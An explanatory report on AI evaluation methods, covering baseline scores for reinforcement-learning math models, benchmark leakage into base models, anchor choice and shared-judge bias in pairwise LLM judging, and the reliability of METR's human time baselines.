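The critics also defended the 64.3% figure by citing two other papers that reported 64.8% and 63.6% for the same model. This support matters because Prabhu co-wrote both the critique and the study that produced the 64.3%.

Other results in that study suggest that a better set-up helps the starting model much more than the trained one. Three research groups had released versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning. In the standardised set-up, these models scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4% on MATH-500. The implied score of 77.8% for the model trained with correct answers in *Spurious Rewards* is in the same range. If the better set-up added 15 points to trained models as well, that model should reach about 93%. The training methods differed, so this is only indirect evidence,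 but it fits the critics' explanation that training partly teaches a model to cope with the test format.

### Which gains remained in a common set-up

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran all models with the same testing software on the same type of rented computer. They used each model's proper prompt format, tuned the sampling settings for each model, and allowed long answers where the model supported them. They averaged ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. Before this, they measured how much individual choices affect scores:

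| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) | up to 15 points |
| Temperature | up to 15 points |
| Top-p (a limit on how unlikely the model's next word may be) | up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | up to 8 points |
| Testing software | 0 points for one model, 4.5 for another |

These effects are large partly because the tests are small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Averaging over several seeds did not remove the difference between computers.

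The next table shows some of the models' scores before and after training, all measured in the standardised set-up. The first five models were trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenThinker was trained on solutions written by a stronger model.

| Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 | 84.9 → 86.6 |
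| DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 | 77.1 → 88.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but almost none of this remained in the paper's results. The first three models in the table started from a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Of all the models that started this way, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved models without this preparation much more. The paper's abstract calls the gains from reinforcement learning modest, which poorly describes a rise from 64.6% to 83.9%. Still, most of these models did no better than the instruction-tuned versions that Alibaba had already released.

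The paper may also have been too strict with some small gains. It found no significant improvement for STILL-3, which gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024. Single runs had standard deviations of 4.8 points before training and 5.5 after, so the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of √((4.8² + 5.5²)/10), or 2.3 points. The gain is 2.6 times as large, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain it. But STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025, so the improvement may be specific to the older questions.

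Published scores can also be too low for the trained model. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested a model from Nvidia on six benchmarks. Its published score was 8.7 points too high on one and 6.4 points too low on another. The average error across all six was almost zero, but anyone who copied a single score could have been wrong by several points in either direction.

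### Baseline models that have seen the test

A baseline can be wrong even if the evaluator runs it perfectly. In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues, in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested whether four recent base models had memorised items from 20 benchmarks. (A base model has learned from large amounts of text but has not yet had further training as an assistant, so researchers often use one as the starting point for experiments.)

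Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and was allowed to keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the benchmark, in order, with the correct answers. One repeated the misspelling "examble" from the original. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the stored answer, and none of this was in the prompt.

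Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of simple science questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and zero. The researchers then recalculated all scores with every leaked item marked wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
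| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted score is a harsh measure, though, because a model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them. A fairer check is to compare its accuracy on leaked items with its accuracy on the rest, which the published percentages make possible:

- On GPQA-Main, a set of 448 hard science questions, ERNIE answered 118 of the 155 leaked questions correctly (76%) but only 147 of the other 293 (50%). The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole set, so leakage probably explains most of ERNIE's lead.
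- On OpenBookQA, it answered 99% of the leaked questions and 97% of the others correctly. Either leakage hardly raised this score, or the model had also memorised questions that it did not write out.

The matching rule can also miss leaks. A model may have seen a test but reproduce none of it, or it may reproduce the questions without the stored solutions. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval, with more tests and different stored solutions. ERNIE reproduced 99% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6% with the stored solution, so it kept nearly all its credit. If reproducing the question alone counted as a leak, ERNIE's overall average would drop to 60.9. On WinoGrande, the rule can count sentences as leaked when they weren't, because they come in nearly identical pairs and a model that sees one can guess the other. This accounts for about half a point of each model's loss.

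Leakage undermines experiments that start from such a model, because training can make memorised answers easier to retrieve without improving the model's reasoning. If c is the share of items that the model has memorised, the measured gain is:

measured gain = c × (gain on memorised items) + (1 − c) × (gain on new items)

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Suppose that c, the share of memorised problems, is 0.546, and that training adds 35 points on memorised problems and 5 on new ones (both invented figures). The measured gain would be 21.4 points, the same as *Spurious Rewards* reported for random rewards, so a large result could come mostly from memory. Leakage can also hide progress. ERNIE already scores 100%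 on HumanEval, so no training method could improve its score.

Experiments on new problems support this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement on them. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model.

However, memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Checking the Checkers* lists two others: the training algorithm may reinforce a useful habit of reasoning in code, or strong models may improve under almost any reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. In both Llama and Qwen, the results depended heavily on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The prompt and the starting model clearly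 matter, so the cause of the original gains remains unresolved.

### Weak baselines in another field

Physicists found a similar problem in research on partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as the speed of a fluid change across space and time. Standard software solves these equations approximately, and many researchers train neural networks to solve them faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed articles that compared the two approaches on equations related to fluids. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline.

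They applied two rules. The first requires the two methods to have either the same accuracy or the same running time. Researchers often break it by reusing the very accurate solver that produced their training data as the baseline. A less accurate network looks fast by comparison, but the same solver would also run faster at a lower resolution. The second rule requires the standard method to be an efficient one for that equation.

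McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine cases, the new baseline was at least a hundred times as fast as the old one, and in seven it beat the neural network. They mostly chose influential articles about simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The count of 60 also depends partly on which methods they judged efficient, though they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Articles with weak baselines tended to report larger improvements, so the largest reported improvements deserve the closest checks.

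### Copying or re-running

These cases show that neither copying a baseline nor running it again is always safer:

| | Copying the score | Running the baseline again |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost none | A full test, preferably with several runs |
| Fairness | The original developer had good reason to find suitable settings, but they may differ from those of the new test | Both models can have the same conditions, but the evaluator may make less effort for a competitor |
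| Error | Any effect of the different set-up remains, however often the evaluator runs the new model | More runs reduce chance errors, but not mistakes in the set-up |
| Withdrawn models | Possible | Impossible |

Stoltz and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose which competitors to include, score those competitors themselves, and select the benchmarks to report. A new run of the baseline is therefore fair only if the baseline gets as much tuning as the new model.

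Researchers who claim that a new method works better should by default rerun the baseline rather than copy a published score. Published MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B range from about 49% to 64.8%, so a copied score could create or hide a gain of 15 points. Even a careful rerun has some random error, which affects every comparison with that baseline, but an evaluator can estimate and reduce it.

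Copying a published score is defensible if the earlier report documents that it used the same items, scorer, harness, settings and token limits as the new evaluation. It is safer if the evaluator first runs one of the older models and gets close to its published score. Copying can also be good enough when the difference between the models is much larger than any plausible effect of the set-up. An error of 15 points could erase a 5-point lead but not a 40-point one. When published scores for the same model differ, a researcher who claims an improvement should use the highest well-documented one.

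Sometimes researchers have to copy the reference score because the developer has withdrawn the older model. The report should then label the score as copied and avoid conclusions that depend on a difference of a few points. If the baseline model may have memorised the test, it is better to compare both models on questions written after their training data was collected.

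## How do a fixed comparison model and a shared AI judge affect rankings?

An error in an ordinary baseline score shifts every model's gain by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. In pairwise judging, however, the baseline is an anchor model, and replacing it can change which model ranks first. The comparisons also share a judge, whose mistakes can affect all of them.

### How anchor-based evaluation works

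Many prompts, such as a request to summarise a patient's record, have no single correct answer that an evaluator could store in a key. Evaluators therefore often ask which of two answers is better:

1. The anchor model answers every prompt, and the evaluator saves its answers.
2. Each candidate model answers the same prompts.
3. For each prompt, an AI judge reads the candidate's answer next to the anchor's and chooses the better one. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so careful evaluators show each pair in both orders and average the results.
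4. The candidate's win rate is the share of prompts on which it beats the anchor, with a tie counting as half a win. The win rates give the ranking.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists results for 72 models. A GPT-4 judge compared each model with an early version of GPT-4 on 500 prompts. This takes about 72 comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair would take 2,556.

Some leaderboards use an anchor model only to fix the scale. GDPval-AA, a test of office work, sets the rating of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Fixing one rating shifts all the others by the same amount, so it doesn't by itself change their order.

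### An example with three winners

Suppose Models A, B and C each write 100 summaries of hospital records. On 20 of the prompts, the quality of their answers differs as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

The judge chooses the answer that is better on at least two criteria. It therefore prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A, so its preferences are non-transitive. On the other 80 prompts, each model wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. Over all 100 prompts, A beats B on 60, B beats C on 60, and C beats A on 60.

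| Anchor | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B |

Each anchor produces a different winner from the same answers and the same judge. (The anchor gets 50% because it would tie with itself.)

Statisticians often convert pairwise results into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a single strength, s:

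probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Under this model, odds multiply, so if A beats B and B beats C with odds of 1.5 to 1 each, A should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. In the example, A wins only 40% of the time. No set of strengths can reproduce this cycle, and fitting the model to all three pairs gives A, B and C equal strengths.

Comparing models only against a fixed anchor can also change which one ranks first, even when the judge's preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose A beats B on 55% of prompts, but A beats the anchor on 70% and B beats it on 75%. Ranking by win rate against the anchor puts B first, even though A wins the direct comparison.

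### How often real judges are inconsistent

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that uses GPT-4 Turbo as its fixed comparison model. They used GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges, and called the judge four times per comparison, twice for each order of the answers.

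They measured inconsistency in two ways. The simpler measure is the share of instructions on which a judge's preferences among three models were non-transitive, counting preferences between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. The other measures how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model, even without a cycle. It predicts each preference from the other two:

log-odds of A over B = log-odds of A over C − log-odds of B over C

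It then averages the distance between the predicted and observed preferences over the three pairs.

As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo was non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models it compared differed greatly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close in ability. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of which models it compared. These rates depend heavily on how a tie is defined. Without the tie range, GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5% falls to 2.9%.

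Most of the inconsistency came from the order of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among the three close models were non-transitive on 68 instructions, and on 67 of these the order affected at least one preference. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's reasoning is also inherently non-transitive, but only one instruction supports that for these three models.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models when they averaged over all instructions. One cycle appeared when they called the judge only once per comparison, with the two answers in random order. Extreme cases like the example above are therefore rare, but the anchor still affected the rankings. When each of the 20 models was used as the anchor in turn, two of the resulting rankings placed, on average, only 61% of the models in the same position. Just four models kept their position in all 20 rankings. These figures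 count a move of one place the same as a move of ten, so they don't show how large the changes were.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models and the Bradley-Terry model turns the results into ratings. They checked the rankings against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. They also tried an adjustment for judges' tendency to favour long answers. The published correlations imply these numbers of disagreements with the human ranking:

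| Method | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 190 |
|---|---|
| One anchor | 35 |
| Round robin | 30 |
| One anchor, adjusted for length | 17 |
| Round robin, adjusted for length | 13 |

The round robin helped, but correcting for length helped much more, perhaps partly because the human ranking was already adjusted for style. A tournament removes the dependence on one comparison model, but the same judge, with the same biases, still decides every match.

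A full tournament also needs many more judge calls. With this set-up, 20 models require 190 comparisons per instruction instead of 19, or about 612,000 judge calls instead of 61,000. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament with fewer comparisons, which matches each new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. In a field of 20, a new model then faces about 5 opponents instead of 19, and the rankings agree with human votes almost as well as those from the full tournament.

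### Why a middling anchor works best

Evaluators without the budget to compare every pair of models can choose a better anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Five open models each judged every pair, for a total of more than 866,000 comparisons. For each judge, the researchers used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking from each anchor with the ranking from all pairs. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

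With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, τ ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 depending on the anchor. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set. With o3 as the anchor, 21 of the 231 model pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 5 for the best anchor, Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength model. Weak anchors also did badly. For all five judges, o3 was the worst anchor.

A very strong anchor wastes prompts because it beats almost everyone. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so those prompts revealed little about which of the others was better. If a share q of the models beats the anchor on a prompt, two models chosen at random get different results with a probability of about:

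2q(1 − q)

The chance that two models get different verdicts against the anchor is 50% when half of the models beat it, but only 9.5% when 5% or 95% of them do. The measured rates were higher because the judges also distinguished clear wins from slight ones. Two models got different verdicts in 61% of cases with o3 Mini as the anchor and in 45% with o3.

The loss increases the number of prompts a benchmark needs. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, a standard test needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting that many takes about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the comparison model and 1,370 with o3, but the benchmark has 750. If the share is 60%, totals of 251 and 341 are enough.

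Adding prompts only partly solves the problem. With about 600 prompts, the average anchor's ranking agreed with human votes about as well as the ranking from all pairs did. The ranking with o3 as the anchor remained much worse, even with all 750 prompts.

The choice of anchor affected agreement with human votes at least as much as the choice of judge. In the paper's summary, the best and worst anchors differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in τ, depending on the judge, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18 when they compared all pairs of models. Even the all-pairs rankings reached a τ of only 0.33 to 0.51 with human votes. A good anchor therefore reproduces the judge's all-pairs ranking with fewer comparisons, but that ranking may still be far from what people prefer.

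Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using an anchor only when necessary:

| Situation | Advice |
|---|---|
| There is a natural baseline, such as an existing method that a new one should improve | Compare models with that baseline, and draw no conclusions about other pairs |
| There are two or three models | Compare every pair |
| Only some comparisons matter | Compare those pairs directly |
| A leaderboard must rank many models | Use a middling anchor, test it on a few prompts first, and report how often it separates models |

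With at least eight models, a preliminary test of ten prompts was enough to estimate fairly accurately how well each anchor would separate them.

However, an anchor that starts in the middle of the rankings becomes a weak one as models improve. In Stanford AIMS Lab's data, the leading model already averaged 0.79 out of 1 against the early version of GPT-4. Replacing the anchor without a bridge run makes new win rates incomparable with old ones.

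### When the judge makes the mistakes

Even evaluations without an anchor can depend on a shared judge. Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, uses a specially trained judge, Omni-Judge, to decide whether a model's answer means the same as the stored one. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, revised the problem statements and set aside 247 problems, such as proofs, that don't suit this kind of scoring. They had both Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini mark five models' answers to the other 4,181.

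| Model | Marked by GPT-5 mini | Marked by Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads Kimi K2 Thinking by three points when GPT-5 mini is the judge, but trails it by more than three and falls to third place when Omni-Judge is. The judges' scores differ most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scores Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini does and Kimi 4 points higher.

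Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. In 14 cases the problem or the stored answer was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it treated two equal expressions as different. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the stored answer was 1/2 + √93/6.

The 96.4% error rate applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed, and they agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers. If the sample was typical, Omni-Judge misjudged about 7% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges got wrong. The mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers, so the audit doesn't directly establish that Gemini deserved its higher score, though the same fault probably explains most of the difference.

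Two judges can give a model almost the same score and still disagree about many individual answers. GPT-5's totals under Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini differ by only one point, or about 44 answers, although the judges disagreed on 338. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

Agreement between judges can also be misleading. The problems set aside included 61 that originally came with an image. On 28 of these, GPT-5 correctly replied that it couldn't solve the problem without the missing information, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

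### Do several judges help?

The earlier version of GDPval-AA used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, and Artificial Analysis now uses a panel. How much a panel helps depends on whether its judges make different mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement is harmless, because certain wrong options are more tempting than others. Some may also come from errors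 in the answer keys.

Shared mistakes distort rankings when a judge grades answers by comparing them with what it would have answered. It accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers that don't. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, which makes the models look closer in ability than they are.

Judges also favour models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how much more often pairs of models gave the same answers than their accuracy would predict. All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model led by 51% to 41%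 on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Excluding a judge from the ranking it produces is therefore not enough to make it neutral.

If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, this is the same formula, 2n/(n + 1), that applies to n models compared with one shared baseline. However large the panel, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to several panels:

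| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models came from different companies and were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they shared more of their errors than the weaker open models did. Using a different type of judge, such as a decision model, may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models' errors correlated with those of language models.

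The correlation for the leading models may be too high, because wrong reference labels make accurate judges appear to err together. If 4% of the labels were wrong, the errors of three judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would have a correlation of about 0.43, even if the judges otherwise made independent mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the result for the ten open judges, but those judges made far more mistakes of their own than the leading models did.

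A majority vote can add little accuracy, as it did with Kohli's panel of nine judges. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the panel's vote matched the majority of 100 people on 72.0% of items, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. On two other tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel is still useful to an evaluator who doesn't know in advance which judge is best, but unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would almost always have been right.

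Counting each vote as separate evidence also makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and had ten judges vote on each pair. On one category of prompts, they found a significant difference in 79% of the samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. This correction is easy to make, but, as with error bars in general, it doesn't account for mistakes that most of the judges share.

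Adding weaker judges to the six leading models doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same data, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies, because the weaker judges made too many errors for their greater independence to compensate.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against reliable answers, because a judge's errors differ between models. This takes human work that judges can only partly replace. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can more than halve the number of reliable labels needed.

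## How far can a human baseline be trusted when many evaluations reuse it?

Evaluators who reuse a human baseline also take over any mistake in how its makers chose, paid or timed the participants.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, drew up a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, and used it to review 115 of them. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI robustly. This weakens common claims of "super-human" performance. Documentation matters even more when others reuse a baseline. If the twelve hospital analysts worked in a hurry, the consultancy that cites their 74% can learn this only from the benchmark's makers.

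METR's time horizon is a good case to study because its estimates for dozens of models rely on one set of human completion times, and METR has published both its data and its doubts about them.

### How human times become time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It has four steps:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock. For most tasks, they get the same instructions and work in the same environment as the AI agents.
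2. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If a task has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates its length.
3. Each model attempts each task several times.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the task's human time.

The curve has this form:

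probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and the fit finds h and β for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. The value h is therefore the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it determines the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.9 should complete 65% of half-hour tasks and 13% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 13 minutes. These times don't measure how long the model itself works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

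The original set had 170 tasks, ranging from choosing the right file in a few seconds to projects of many hours. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### How noisy the human times are

The published horizons treat each human time as exact. In March 2026, METR compared different people's times on the same task and found that about 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length, which it inferred from the average. For tasks that had both successful attempts and an estimate made beforehand, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. A two-hour task could therefore be recorded as taking half an hour or eight hours.

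Averaging several attempts reduces the noise. Given the spread that METR measured, the average of three successful attempts should be within a factor of about 1.8 of the task's true length 80% of the time. When the length is estimated instead, there is only one estimate, so averaging can't reduce its error.

Random noise in the human times can still bias the horizons of the strongest models. Many of the longest recorded times are too long by chance, so a model that solves a "16-hour" task may have solved one that actually takes people six hours. METR therefore thinks noise raises the 50% horizons of the leading models. Noise also tends to lower 80% horizons.

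To estimate the size of the effect, METR added noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times without noise. When it added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 rose by between 0 and 150%. The extrapolation lowered that model's horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to about 7 hours and 40 minutes, but hardly changed the horizons of models older than Claude Opus 4.5. METR's overall estimate for leading models is a reduction of about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. A simpler test, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered the horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%.

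METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the human times. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave little indication of the upper limit of its ability.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose that every recorded time is too long by the same factor, c, because METR's participants work more slowly than the experts they represent. If t becomes ct in the formula, the probabilities stay the same as long as h becomes ch. The fit therefore multiplies every horizon by c and leaves β unchanged:

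log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + log₂ c

The last term is the same for all models, so it shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. The doubling time and the ratio between any two models' horizons therefore remain correct, but forecasts of when models will reach a given horizon change. If the recorded times are twice as long as they should be and horizons double every 131 days, models reach each milestone 131 days later than the trend line predicts.

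An error that grows with task length also changes the slope. A simple version is:

recorded time = c × (true time)^γ

With γ above 1, the overstatement is larger for long tasks. The measured doubling time is then the true one divided by γ, so progress looks too fast. How much this matters depends on the range of horizons in the comparison. Suppose that the times at the upper end of the range are too long by a factor of two and those at the lower end are correct. One of the measured doublings is then spurious:

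| Comparison | Growth in horizon | Measured doublings | Real doublings | Increase in doubling time after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 seconds to 320 minutes | 13.2 | 12.2 | 8% |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 to 320 minutes | 6.5 | 5.5 | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 to 320 minutes | 2.4 | 1.4 | 71% |

The long-run trend is much more reliable than any claim about a single year. METR argues in a note on the limits of its method that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would hardly affect the doubling time. The note also includes a caveat from METR researcher Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks had no human baseline, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

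The likely errors don't all point the same way:

| Source of error | Tasks most affected | Effect on apparent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Participants are slower than the intended experts by a constant factor | All | None |
| People spend time reading instructions and learning how to submit | Short | Too slow |
| METR discards failed attempts | Long | Too slow |
| Stronger participants take the harder tasks | Long | Too slow |
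| Chance overstates the longest times | Long | Too fast |
| Researchers misjudge tasks that nobody completed | Long | Either |

In recordings of 50 attempts, Kwa and colleagues found that people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent 25 to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also leaves failed attempts out of its average, which loses information, because a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish.

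*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3.

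This correction for failed attempts and METR's correction for noise have opposite effects. If they simply multiplied, a 30% reduction and a 28 to 47% increase would leave a leading model's horizon between 10% lower and 3% higher. This calculation is rough because the two interact, but it shows why correcting only one known error may not bring an estimate closer to the truth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger participants had taken the harder tasks, and asked METR for the necessary data. Such a bias could change the horizon's doubling time as well as its level.

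### A new set of tasks

In early 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The revision gave 26 of the changed tasks a new human time. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy to exploit.

METR's new task set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old set, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the 14. The share of long tasks with measured times fell from 43% to 16% just as these tasks became more important for ranking the leading models. The new tasks narrowed the confidence intervals, but they are calculated as if the estimated times were exact.

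METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The table gives some of the horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

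The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so the change made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but it was the doubling time that fell by roughly 20%. Doublings per year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8, so horizons grew by a factor of 6.9 a year on the new tasks, compared with 4.6 on the old ones.

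METR did not separate the effect of the revised human times from the effect of the new tasks. The comparison of Vivaria and Inspect showed that the simultaneous move between the two frameworks explains little of the change. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the old and new figures measure slightly different things.

The new doubling time lies just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but most of the tasks were the same.

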